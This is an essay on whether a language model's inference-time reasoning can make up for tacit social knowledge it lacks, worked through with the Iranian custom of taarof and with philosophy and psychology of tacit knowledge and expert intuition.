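# Can reasoning make up for missing tacit social knowledge in language models?

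## What are tacit social knowledge and inference-time reasoning?

Tacit social knowledge is knowledge of how to behave among other people that someone shows in their actions but cannot fully put into words. Inference-time reasoning, or thinking, is text that a language model generates to work on a problem before its final answer. People now ask language models to draft their letters, advise them on manners and speak for them in other languages, and much of that work depends on social rules that few people ever state. When a model lacks such a rule, thinking for longer may help, but this depends largely on what exactly is missing, as the example of a taxi fare shows.

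### The taxi driver's offer

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) describes a ride in Iran that ends with the driver telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The passenger, who is Iranian, recognises the offer as a courtesy, protests that she couldn't possibly accept, and insists on paying. A foreigner might thank him warmly and get out. The exchange is an example of taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people defer to one another, play down their own merits and make offers they may not mean. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* entry, people throughout the country practise it, whatever their religion, ethnic group or language.

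The Iranian passenger does this without thinking. The foreigner would need to know quite a lot. She would have to know that the driver's sentence tells her nothing about the fare. She would have to know the right reply, and how long to keep it up. Evason, in *Iranian Culture*, an etiquette guide for Australians, gives the rule for shops: a shopkeeper's refusal of payment is a token, and the customer should protest just as politely and not accept. (Iranians can get into real trouble, she adds, when Australians take them at their word, because the offers can go beyond what they can afford.)

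But a rule that works in one setting can be wrong in another. A guest in an Iranian home declines tea at first and accepts on the third offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Persian world of 'ta'arof'* (2015). A passenger who applied the same rule in a taxi would stop insisting on paying at the third refusal and wrongly accept a free ride.

The rule "refuse at first" also doesn't hold for every drink. If a boss gets up to pour herself coffee and offers an employee some, he should begin by declining. If an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could look disrespectful. These two cases, both from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, look almost the same in writing. Taarof is also looser between close friends. Some offers are sincere, and Encyclopaedia Iranica describes these as often hard to tell apart from insincere ones. Persian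 speakers learn these distinctions through years of immersion and other people's reactions, with little or no formal teaching.

### Tacit knowledge and social norms

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, named this sort of knowledge "tacit". His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how they do it. His article *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, from the same year, adds the example of a cyclist who stays upright with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. A rider who tips by an angle *a* while travelling at speed *v* must steer towards the side she is falling to, along a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*a*, but nobody has learned to ride by memorising this formula.

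Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. The cyclist relies on many small movements and sensations while she attends to the riding. Polanyi calls her awareness of the riding focal and her awareness of the movements and sensations subsidiary. She may be unable to identify what she knows in this subsidiary way, let alone report it. Turning her attention to it can even spoil the performance, just as a pianist who concentrates on his fingers may no longer be able to play.

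He conceded that people can communicate some tacit knowledge. In a passage from the book that Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* quotes, a witness who cannot describe a face can still choose noses and mouths from a police collection of pictures. But she cannot say how she matches the pictures to her memory.

Taarof is easier to put into words than how we recognise a face, and guidebooks can explain a fair amount of it in a page. They mostly leave out the insider's judgement of a particular offer, given who makes it and in what tone of voice, so "tacit" is better treated as a matter of degree. Scholars disagree about whether the remaining part can be put into words. Many writers on management treat tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, thinks they have misread Polanyi, and that people can show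 such knowledge in what they do but cannot convert it into statements.

Much of what the Iranian passenger knows concerns other people's expectations. A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what behaviour is acceptable, which the group upholds by approval and disapproval. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has worked out the most exact version of this idea. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), she sets four conditions for a social norm to exist, each necessary and together sufficient:

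- contingency: people know of the rule and take it to apply to a certain type of situation;
- empirical expectations: they believe that enough other people follow it;
- normative expectations: they believe that other people think it ought to be followed;
- conditional preferences: they prefer to follow it given those beliefs, and might well stop if the beliefs changed.

The passenger insists on paying because she knows the custom, believes that other passengers pay, and believes that the driver thinks she should insist. She doesn't have to like doing so. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, separates preferring from liking with the example of someone who loves chocolate ice cream but chooses vanilla because of an allergy. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes young Iranians as despairing of taarof and complaining about it while they continue to practise it.

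Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, along with traffic rules, because people who conform to a convention give up nothing they want. Social norms in her strict sense often go against narrow self-interest. Taarof seems to include both, since a speaker gives up nothing by choosing the humble verb over the neutral one, but a passenger who insists on paying gives up a free ride.

Her account also allows for the difference between the insider and the foreigner. She describes two routes to behaviour. On the deliberational route, a person consciously weighs the options and their consequences. On the heuristic route, cues that resemble situations the person remembers activate a stored rule, probably in a split second and outside awareness. People often mix the two, but someone with no stored rule for Iranian taxis can only deliberate. A model that must reason its way to the right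 reply is in roughly the same position.

### How a model picks up norms from text

A language model has no first-hand experience of taking a taxi or of a driver's disapproval. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes its basic training as a guessing task. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and training adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) until the predictions improve. The model will better predict an Iranian passenger's reply to a taxi driver in a novel if its parameters capture something of taarof.

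A language model can learn taarof from descriptions, such as an etiquette guide, or from any scene, letter or transcript in which people practise it. Knowledge that nobody can fully state can get into writing through this second kind of text, because someone writing a dialogue only has to get the dialogue right. How much a model can learn this way is an empirical question. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) describes everyday norms as typically unwritten, dependent on context and variable between cultures, which makes them a hard test for a system that learns only from text.

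Prohibitions may be even harder to learn. Bicchieri points out that when people obey a prohibition, nobody sees the forbidden behaviour, so newcomers learn rules such as not staring at passers-by only by trial and error. Written accounts probably fill some of this gap, since people like to tell stories about blunders.

Encoded knowledge is information stored in a model's parameters, whether or not the model can retrieve it when asked. Budding recounts an experiment in which researchers edited a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The edited model also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit had affected more than one memorised sentence. Budding calls such knowledge tacit, following the philosopher Martin Davies, who uses the term for a rule that nobody wrote into the system explicitly but that corresponds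 to a structure inside it which causes its behaviour. Because Polanyi used "tacit" to discuss what a knower can tell, rather than how a system stores a rule, "encoded" is the less confusing word for models.

Correct behaviour does not reveal which rule a model has encoded. Suppose one model follows the rule "in Iran, insist on paying" and another follows "in Iran, decline every offer". Both would insist on paying the taxi driver who offers a free ride, and their replies would differ only when the chief executive offers tea.

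### Reasoning traces, and how to switch them off

A model writes its output one word or piece of a word at a time. It computes each one from all the text before it, including its own output so far, and uses a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer the driver immediately, it must choose between thanks and protest using only the computation for the first few words. If it first writes notes, called a reasoning trace, it gets more computation and can use the notes when it answers.

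In the taxi case, a model might reason in its trace that the ride is in Iran, where people often decline payment out of courtesy, so the passenger should insist on paying. It might instead reason that the driver has made a generous offer and that turning down a gift can hurt the giver, so the passenger should accept with warm thanks. Both traces are fluent, and each step follows well enough from the one before. They differ only in the premise about Iran, which the model may or may not know.

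Any language model will produce some reasoning if the user asks it to work step by step. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to reason at length, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, writing a reasoning trace and an answer each time. A program or another model scores the answers, and the training makes the kinds of trace that led to high scores more likely. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result. Manners have no such automatic check, so scoring replies to taarof scenarios, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did for their benchmark, requires someone to first write down the reply that Iranians expect. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly improves how a model uses the information it has, and is unlikely to add much information about customs such as taarof.

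Researchers test what the thinking contributes by varying it while keeping the model's parameters fixed. Many recent models have a setting that turns the trace on or off, so researchers ask each question in both modes and compare the answers. They can also vary the trace's length by choosing a level of effort, capping the number of words, cutting the trace short and requiring an answer, or adding a word such as "wait" where the model was about to stop. Letting a fixed model use more computation on a question is called test-time scaling.

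The method has some pitfalls. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, ordinary model gives much weaker evidence, because the two may have learned different things about Iran in training. When the model determines the length of its own reasoning traces, they tend to be longer on harder questions, so long traces can accompany wrong answers without causing them. To test the effect of length, the experimenter has to set it. An instruction to give only the answer may not switch reasoning off. Strimling and colleagues told their models to write only a number, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasons before answering regardless. The same model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a fair comparison needs several runs in each mode.

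### Four ways in which a norm can be missing

A model that thanks the driver and leaves has got the norm wrong. This error could have at least four causes, and the effect of thinking should depend on which one it is.

1. The model never encoded the norm. Its training text contained too little about taarof, or the training failed to retain it. This makes the taxi an information-limited case: the model holds too little information for more thinking to help. Accuracy should stay about where it was, unless the norm is one that can be derived from general principles and the facts of the situation. The wrong answer may come with better arguments.

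2. The model encoded the norm but does not recall it. Perhaps the question is in English and resembles a thousand other taxi rides. Thinking should help here, though unreliably, since the trace has to touch on something that brings taarof up, such as the country or the oddness of a free ride. A hint from the user should help at least as much.

3. The model recalls the norm but does not apply it. It defines taarof perfectly well on request, or even mentions it in the trace, and then thanks the driver anyway. The gain from thinking should be most dependable in this situation, because the model only has to connect two things it already has in hand. Like a failure of recall, this is a compute-limited case: the model holds enough information but has not yet extracted or combined it. Thinking could still do damage if the model talks itself out of the norm, say on the ground that one should take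 people at their word.

4. The norm is too local or too recent to be in any text. Imagine that the drivers at one taxi rank agreed last month to drop the ritual, because tourists kept accepting. No amount of training on existing text would supply that, and neither would thinking. It might make things worse, as the model could reason with growing confidence from the general custom to the wrong reply. The useful thing that thinking could do is lead the model to notice that it does not know, and to ask or abstain.

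Researchers can partly separate these cases by asking the model to define taarof, giving it a hint, or stating the norm in the question. If the model still thanks the driver when the question states the norm, it has trouble applying the norm. If a hint improves its answer, the model had already encoded the norm, provided the hint didn't give the answer away. Showing that a model lacks the norm is harder, because a model that fails after ten hints might have succeeded with an eleventh. One set of test questions can also include all four cases, and a single score comparing results with reasoning on and off averages over them, so it shows no change if reasoning corrects twenty answers and spoils twenty others.

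## Can explicit reasoning replace tacit knowledge in principle?

A reasoning trace consists of sentences. A model that reasons its way to the right reply in the taxi is trying to use sentences to do what the Iranian passenger does without them. Several philosophers have argued that sentences can never be enough on their own, because someone still has to pick the right ones and apply them well. They were writing about people, mostly long before language models, but their arguments apply to a trace with little change. The arguments show that reasoning always needs some tacit ability, but they leave open whether the abilities a model already has can make up for the one it lacks.

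### Ryle's regress

The best-known argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that every intelligent act consists of two acts, considering a rule and then following it. On this view, a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook. Ryle thought experience contradicted this, since people do many clever things for which nobody has formulated any rules. His examples include joking and tactful manners.

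His main objection is a regress:

1. Suppose that acting intelligently always requires considering a suitable rule first.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. They can think of an irrelevant rule, or misjudge what it requires here.
3. So to consider the rule intelligently, a person would first have to consider a second rule, about how to consider rules.
4. The second rule would require a third, and so on, and nobody could ever begin.

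People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point in *Acting Automatically* with the example of an instruction manual. Anyone who follows the manual must already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. A second manual could explain that, but reading it would take further skills.

Ryle identified two places where the regress starts. A person first has to think of the maxim that fits, out of thousands. The person then has to apply it, and a maxim is too general to cover every detail of a particular case. A soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy. Both problems come up in the taxi example.

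| Step | What a guidebook could state | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the offer may be a courtesy | Iranians often refuse payment out of politeness | Whether "Be my guest this time" is such a refusal |
| Choose the rule | Insist on paying drivers and shopkeepers; accept tea on the third offer | Which rule covers a case that the book doesn't list, such as a neighbour who gives a lift |
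| Decide whether the driver means it | Taarof is looser between close friends | Whether this driver, in this tone of voice, means it |
| Reply | Some stock phrases of protest | How warmly to protest, and when to stop |

A diligent author could move some of the right-hand column into the middle one, for example by adding that a driver who starts to look annoyed at the money probably means his offer. The reader would then have to tell annoyance from a good performance of generosity. Each addition reduces the judgement the reader needs but doesn't eliminate it.

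The regress refutes the claim that all intelligent action rests on consulting rules, but it leaves room for consulting them sometimes. Ryle accepted that people often reflect in order to act properly, as chess players do. Someone with good general judgement who lacks one rule can read it in a guidebook and behave well. The foreign passenger is roughly in that position, because she already understands fares, courtesies and embarrassment. Ryle also observed that people can plan shrewdly and then perform stupidly. A model makes that kind of mistake when it mentions taarof in its trace and thanks the driver anyway.

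### Wittgenstein on following a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises a more radical worry about applying rules. If a person always needs an interpretation to get from a rule to an action, then any action agrees with the rule under one interpretation and conflicts with it under another, so the rule doesn't determine which action is correct.

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her past sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When she is asked for 68 + 57, nothing in her past sums makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. She could appeal to a general instruction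 she has learned, but a sceptic can reinterpret its words just as he can reinterpret the plus sign to mean quaddition.

The same thing can happen with taarof. If a passenger's drivers have always given in after two refusals, her behavior fits both "insist on paying" and "insist on paying until the third refusal", which is the rule for tea. Writing down the first rule would rule out the second, but would leave it unclear what counts as insisting, such as whether she may put the money on the seat and walk off.

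Wittgenstein answers that the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding. There has to be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, and this grasp shows in what people call following the rule and going against it. Following a rule is a practice that people learn through training. Asked how he knows how to go on, he replies that "my reasons will soon give out. And then I shall act, without reasons." Communication also requires people to agree in their judgements, not just their definitions. Two Iranians might define taarof identically, but the custom wouldn't work unless they usually agreed on which offers were token ones.

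Philosophers still argue about what makes one continuation correct. Some say it depends on the answers a speaker is disposed to give. Kripke objected that some numbers are too large for any speaker to add, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Others treat meaning as a basic fact that needs no explanation in other terms.

This puzzle applies to addition as much as to social rules, and language models can add. In the taxi example, the correct way to apply "insist on paying" depends on what drivers and passengers in Iran continue to accept, which the wording of the rule doesn't determine. A model can interpret the rule carefully in its trace and still apply it incorrectly, with nothing in the trace to reveal the error.

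Wittgenstein's account of learning is rather encouraging. He says that when he teaches a concept through examples and practice to someone who lacks it, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself." A model gets an enormous number of examples, but in its basic training it gets much less of the guidance that Wittgenstein's pupil also receives from a teacher, who encourages him or holds him back as he tries.

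### Dreyfus and Collins on what rules leave out

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied this kind of argument to computers. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026), his 1972 critique was that symbolic AI (programs that work by explicit rules) could be expected to fail because skilled performance rests on embodied, situated know-how that rules cannot capture. He came to describe everyday expertise as skilled coping, in which an expert sees what the situation calls for and responds without the rules a beginner needs. On this view, the Iranian passenger hears the driver's remark as a courtesy from the start and protests in response, rather than running very quickly through the table above.

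Dreyfus was criticizing programs built from hand-written rules, which language models have replaced. His prediction doesn't transfer directly to a neural network, which isn't built that way, but it applies better to a model's written reasoning. A model that works through stated rules about Iran one at a time resembles his beginner, and he would have expected it to handle standard cases correctly and unusual ones clumsily.

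The sociologist Harry Collins thought that the word "tacit" covered several different things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated three kinds, and Chuma and colleagues list his verdict on whether each can become explicit:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how people stand to one another. They keep it secret, or take it for granted, or don't realise that the listener lacks it. They could state it.
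- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as balancing on a bicycle does. A machine can reproduce it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it only by living in that society. Collins did not expect anyone to make it explicit in the foreseeable future.

Cycling involves both somatic and collective tacit knowledge. A rider needs somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to ride in traffic, which depends on what local road users expect of one another.

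The rule "insist on paying the driver" is relational tacit knowledge. Iranians don't mention it to each other because everyone knows it, but an etiquette guide can state it in a line. Somatic knowledge, such as the gesture that goes with the protest, hardly matters to a model that only writes. Judging a particular offer and keeping up with taarof as it changes both take collective knowledge. If Collins is right about collective knowledge, a model could reason correctly from every guidebook and still make mistakes that no resident of Tehran would make.

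But Collins also learned to discuss the search for gravitational waves fluently by spending many years among the physicists doing it, although he never did any of the work himself. He called this interactional expertise, meaning command of the language of a practice, gained through conversation with the people who practise it. This is a hopeful precedent for language models. A reply to a taxi driver is also talk, so someone with full command of the language of taarof would have most of the skill.

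Collins's case is a limited precedent for language models. He talked with physicists who could correct him, and he already shared a society with them, whereas a model mostly reads. More importantly, he gained his expertise through exposure to a great deal of physicists' talk, rather than by reasoning from what he knew of physics. Interactional expertise is therefore a better argument for training a model on more Persian conversation than for letting it think longer.

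### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Ryle's regress was part of a case for separating knowing how from knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected the separation in *Knowing How* (2001). They argued that "she knows how to reply" has the same grammatical form as "she knows where to sit" and "she knows when to leave", which mean that she knows a fact that answers a question. They concluded that for her to know how to reply to the driver is to know, of some way of replying, that it is a way for her to reply.

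They also denied that a person must consider a fact before using it. Someone who knows that a door opens when she turns the knob just turns the knob. If people can use facts without first considering them, Ryle's regress does not arise.

An obvious difficulty is that a non-swimmer can watch a swimmer, know that *that* is a way to swim, and still sink. Stanley and Williamson answer that knowing how to swim requires knowing the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in the form that guides action. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, doubts that this helps. One can still ask whether the person entertains the fact under the correct mode, and doing so looks like the ability that needed explaining. She also thinks that calling the process preconscious leaves its success unexplained.

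This dispute matters less than one might expect for the model in the taxi, because neither view implies that reasoning alone would supply what the model lacks. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the model that thanks the driver may be missing a fact, which a user could state in one sentence but the model could not work out by thinking. If Ryle is right, it lacks an ability, which people gain through practice. The term "practical mode of presentation" does seem to describe something real, if vaguely. A model that can define taarof and still takes the free ride knows the fact in one form but not in the form that would guide its reply.

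### The tacit abilities behind a trace

Ryle's regress would stop a model that had to consult a rule before writing each word, but no language model does that, because its parameters are not a list of rules that another part of it reads. When a trace includes the sentence "Iranians often decline payment out of courtesy", the model has selected that sentence from thousands of true sentences about Iran and taxis without stating a rule for selecting it. It then moves to "so the passenger should insist" without stating a rule for that step either. Ryle located the regress in selection and application, and the model does both tacitly.

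Human reasoning may work similarly. Chuma and colleagues cite the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who view reasoning as a kind of intuitive inference about reasons. If so, people never replace tacit knowledge with explicit reasoning, but use one piece of tacit knowledge, such as a sense of what is relevant, to make up for another they lack.

This reply to Ryle assumes that a network's parameters can contain tacit knowledge. Budding defends the assumption with Martin Davies's account, which sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. When several inputs share a meaning, a common mechanism must take each of them to its output. Those inputs must also share some internal property that engages the mechanism.

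The second condition excludes rote memory. Suppose a model insists on paying both when "the driver refuses the fare" and when "the cabbie waves the money away". On Davies's account, it has tacit knowledge of the norm only if one internal structure produces both replies. A model that had stored the two phrases separately would give the same replies but fail on a third wording.

Davies thought neural networks of this kind would fail the third condition. They represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs have no single property in common. Budding argues that requiring a single shared property is too strict. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings get similar internal representations, and she thinks this similarity is enough for the model to process them along the same path.

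Budding's evidence is the model-editing work of Meng and colleagues (2022), the source of the relocated Eiffel Tower example. When they changed one fact in an early model called GPT-J, its answers to paraphrases usually changed too, while unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if a common mechanism produced the answers to the paraphrases. Hase and colleagues (2023) then found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng and colleagues had found where the fact was stored. A tower's location is also much simpler than a norm with exceptions for friends and chief executives. So there is fair evidence that a network can hold a fact tacitly in Davies's sense, but Budding's case leaves open whether any model holds taarof that way.

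*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the bolder claim that whatever makes language models better than expert systems cannot be written as rules. Expert systems are programs that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and coding their answers as if-then rules. The paper argues by contradiction. If a set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does, that set would amount to an expert system. But expert systems turned out to be far weaker than language models, so the paper concludes that no such set exists.

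The argument is weak where it relies on history. Engineers' failure to write good enough rules shows only that the rules they wrote were inadequate. A vastly larger set might do better, even if no human had the patience to write or read it.

Cheng's second argument is that no number of if-then rules can capture variables that continuously affect one another. In the Zhuangzi, an ancient Chinese text, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect ease. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has just pushed. Cheng therefore rejects Collins's view that cyclists cannot use the physics of cycling only because people compute too slowly. But Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle relates speed, tilt and the curve of the path, all of which vary continuously, and it fits on one line. Coupling alone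 therefore doesn't make knowledge impossible to write down, though having dozens of coupled variables that nobody knows how to measure might.

Tact can work this way. How warmly the passenger should protest depends on the driver's manner, which depends partly on how the passenger protested a moment ago. Cheng's argument applies much better to this back-and-forth than to the basic rule, which a guidebook states in a few words. A model also doesn't have to put all its competence into the trace, because the parameters that produced the trace also produce the reply and can draw on knowledge that isn't in the trace.

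### A theory of appropriateness

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use language models as a model of people. They propose that a person decides what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, and that most social behaviour comes from answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? They contrast this with the procedure economists usually describe, in which a person lists the options, works out the consequences of each, and chooses the one with the highest expected value. In their view, that procedure is itself a norm that people learn to follow in certain settings.

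Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms from implicit ones. People can put explicit norms into words, as they do with laws and proverbs, and these norms influence them only when they bring them to mind. The equivalent for a language model is text in the prompt or the reasoning trace. Implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand when talking, guide behaviour but are hard to put into words. They are stored in the brain's long-term connections, or in the model's parameters, and people may not notice their influence at all. In their account, the same network produces both intuition and deliberation, and deliberation is simply a longer chain of thought.

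Their own example of useful deliberation is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but writing out the two equations in a chain of thought gives the correct answer, 5 cents. The solver needs only the information in the question and some algebra it already knows.

In the taxi case, by contrast, a foreigner who follows the economists' procedure would wrongly predict that refusing the driver's offer will hurt him, and so accept it. If she asks the three questions instead, the first may help, since "a taxi ride in Iran" could remind her of something she has read. To answer the third, she needs the norm itself, so she has to guess unless she already has it in memory or in her habits.

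How bad the guess will be depends on the norm. Leibo and colleagues regard most norms as arbitrary, meaning their content could just as well have been different, so a newcomer has to learn them from evidence about the group. They allow that some, such as norms that make cooperation possible, are probably not. A visitor could work out that somebody must pay taxi drivers because they need to earn a living, but she could hardly work out that three refusals are final for an offer of tea and not for a taxi fare.

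Even experts may be unable to derive what they do from first principles. The Hadza of Tanzania get most of their meat by hunting with bows they make. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which expert Hadza bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and mostly justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". They had inherited a good procedure without the theory behind it. An outsider might eventually build a decent bow by reasoning from physics, because physics constrains what works, but taarof has no such physical constraints to reason from.

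Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic than Collins that a model could get such knowledge from text. They assume that a language model trained on enough of a culture's text is a good stand-in for what adults in that culture share. Collins would say that this shared knowledge stays in the society and keeps changing there, so a model trained on last year's text would miss what has changed since. The disagreement is largely empirical, and the answer probably varies by norm. For example, Iranians have long written about taarof, but nobody may ever write about a change of custom at one taxi rank.

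Leibo and colleagues also expect implicit norms to win when they conflict with explicit ones. They point out that people can argue themselves out of an explicit obligation, for instance by deciding that they needn't give to the poor because richer people don't. Implicit norms are much harder to argue away, and change through repetition. A model whose parameters favour thanking people for gifts could therefore state the taarof rule in its reasoning trace, then find a reason to treat this driver as an exception.

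This part of the theory is a rather strong prediction. Leibo and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They support the prediction with psychological studies and the observation that changing a model's parameters alters its behaviour more robustly than instructing it does. They also accept that people can override a habit by attending to a rule. Researchers can measure how often a stated norm overrides a trained tendency.

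On this account, an explicit norm becomes implicit with enough repetition. A traveller who spends a year in Tehran might begin by reciting the guidebook in every taxi and end by protesting without thinking. Reasoning while answering doesn't change a model in this way, because its parameters stay fixed. It could reason correctly through a hundred taxi rides and be no better prepared for the next one, unless someone saved its notes or trained it on them.

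## When does deliberation help or harm skilled human judgement?

Polanyi's pianist plays worse when he concentrates on his fingers. If manners work the same way, an Iranian passenger who reasoned about the driver's offer might reply worse than one who answered without thinking. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea since the 1960s, and only some of their famous results held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The choice of participants also matters, because thinking can only disrupt knowledge a person already has.

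### How experts decide by recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who must give orders too quickly to draw up a list of options. The researchers expected the commanders to save time by comparing only two options, but most of them considered just one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, summarise Klein's explanation, the recognition-primed decision model:

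1. The fire resembles a pattern that the commander has stored over ten or more years of fighting fires and imagining them, and a plausible action comes to mind.
2. He imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work on this fire.
3. If it would, he gives the order. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it.
4. If he can't easily fix the flaw, he takes the next most plausible action and returns to step 2.

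The commanders do deliberate, but about an option they came to by recognition. The foreigner in the taxi can go through the same steps with much worse results. She thinks of saying thank you and imagines that the driver will be pleased, because both the idea and the imagined reaction come from her experience with drivers at home.

By one estimate, chess masters can similarly recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board, which lets them see a good move without calculating every continuation. Herbert Simon, who helped produce that estimate, concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

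Experts often cannot say what they have recognised. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and compiled a list of the signs they had recognised, which made a good part of their tacit knowledge explicit. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a doctor who reasoned from adult patients would have taken them as evidence against infection. The researchers later turned the list into a training course for new nurses.

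### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance, but he still felt he understood each new candidate as well as before.

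He and Klein expected to disagree, and mostly didn't. They concluded that skilled intuition requires two things:

- a regular environment, in which there are valid cues to what is going on or what will happen next;
- an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Firefighting, nursing and chess meet both conditions. Picking stocks and forecasting politics decades ahead do not meet the first, a regular environment, however experienced the forecaster is. Poker meets it, because an environment can be regular and still involve luck. Expertise also tends to vary between tasks within the same job. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud.

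Everyday manners seem to meet both conditions for an insider. A passenger in Tehran hears polite offers all her life and sees at once how people take her replies. A visitor may be worse off than someone with no feedback at all, because the feedback she gets can mislead her. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback "wicked". He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would develop typhoid, and didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Similarly, a visitor who accepts a driver's polite offer of a free ride might get a smile because the driver is too polite to object, and conclude that she had behaved well.

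Her confidence would not be a reliable sign that her hunch was skilled. According to Kahneman and Klein, skilled and unskilled hunches feel the same. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, so several pieces of weak evidence that repeat one another can leave them very sure of themselves.

When intuition doesn't meet one of these conditions, a more deliberate procedure often does better. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas did clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. This supports writing a rule down and following it, but not necessarily thinking longer about each case.

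Thinking longer helps people who already know the relevant rule but haven't used it. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many people they would recruit for various experiments. The statisticians answered from intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer. About half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard give the quick, wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, although they surely know enough algebra to solve it.

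### Learning and measuring what people cannot state

Laboratory evidence that people can learn rules they cannot state goes back to Arthur Reber's *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). Reber asked students to memorise strings of letters without telling them that he had generated the strings from an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they followed the rules. The students got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but could say little about how they had done it.

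Many laboratories have since repeated the basic result, usually with somewhat lower scores. It is less clear what the students learn. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) found that people who had studied only the permitted letter pairs did nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. The students may therefore have learned fragments of the strings, some of which they could report, rather than the grammar itself.

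Reber also reported in 1976 that students did worse if he told them in advance to look for rules. The evidence that deliberation interferes with tacit learning in this way is mixed. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) found no such difference, and Reber's later work found that looking for rules helped when he arranged the strings to make the pattern easy to see. Looking for a rule probably does harm mainly when people are likely to find a wrong one.

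Unlike a test on an artificial grammar, a test on office politics has no answer key. Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg tried to measure tacit knowledge of working life in *Practical Intelligence in Real-World Pursuits* (1985). They wrote short scenarios, such as a young academic wanting tenure or a manager wanting promotion, and listed things the person might do next. Test takers rated how good or important each action was, and scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of successful people in the field.

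Scores rose with experience and correlated modestly with signs of success such as salary or publications, but only weakly with a test of verbal reasoning. In a later study of 45 managers on a leadership course, the scores correlated 0.61 with performance in simulated management tasks, compared with 0.38 for IQ scores (1 is a perfect correlation). Sternberg argued from such results that practical intelligence is largely separate from the kind that IQ tests measure.

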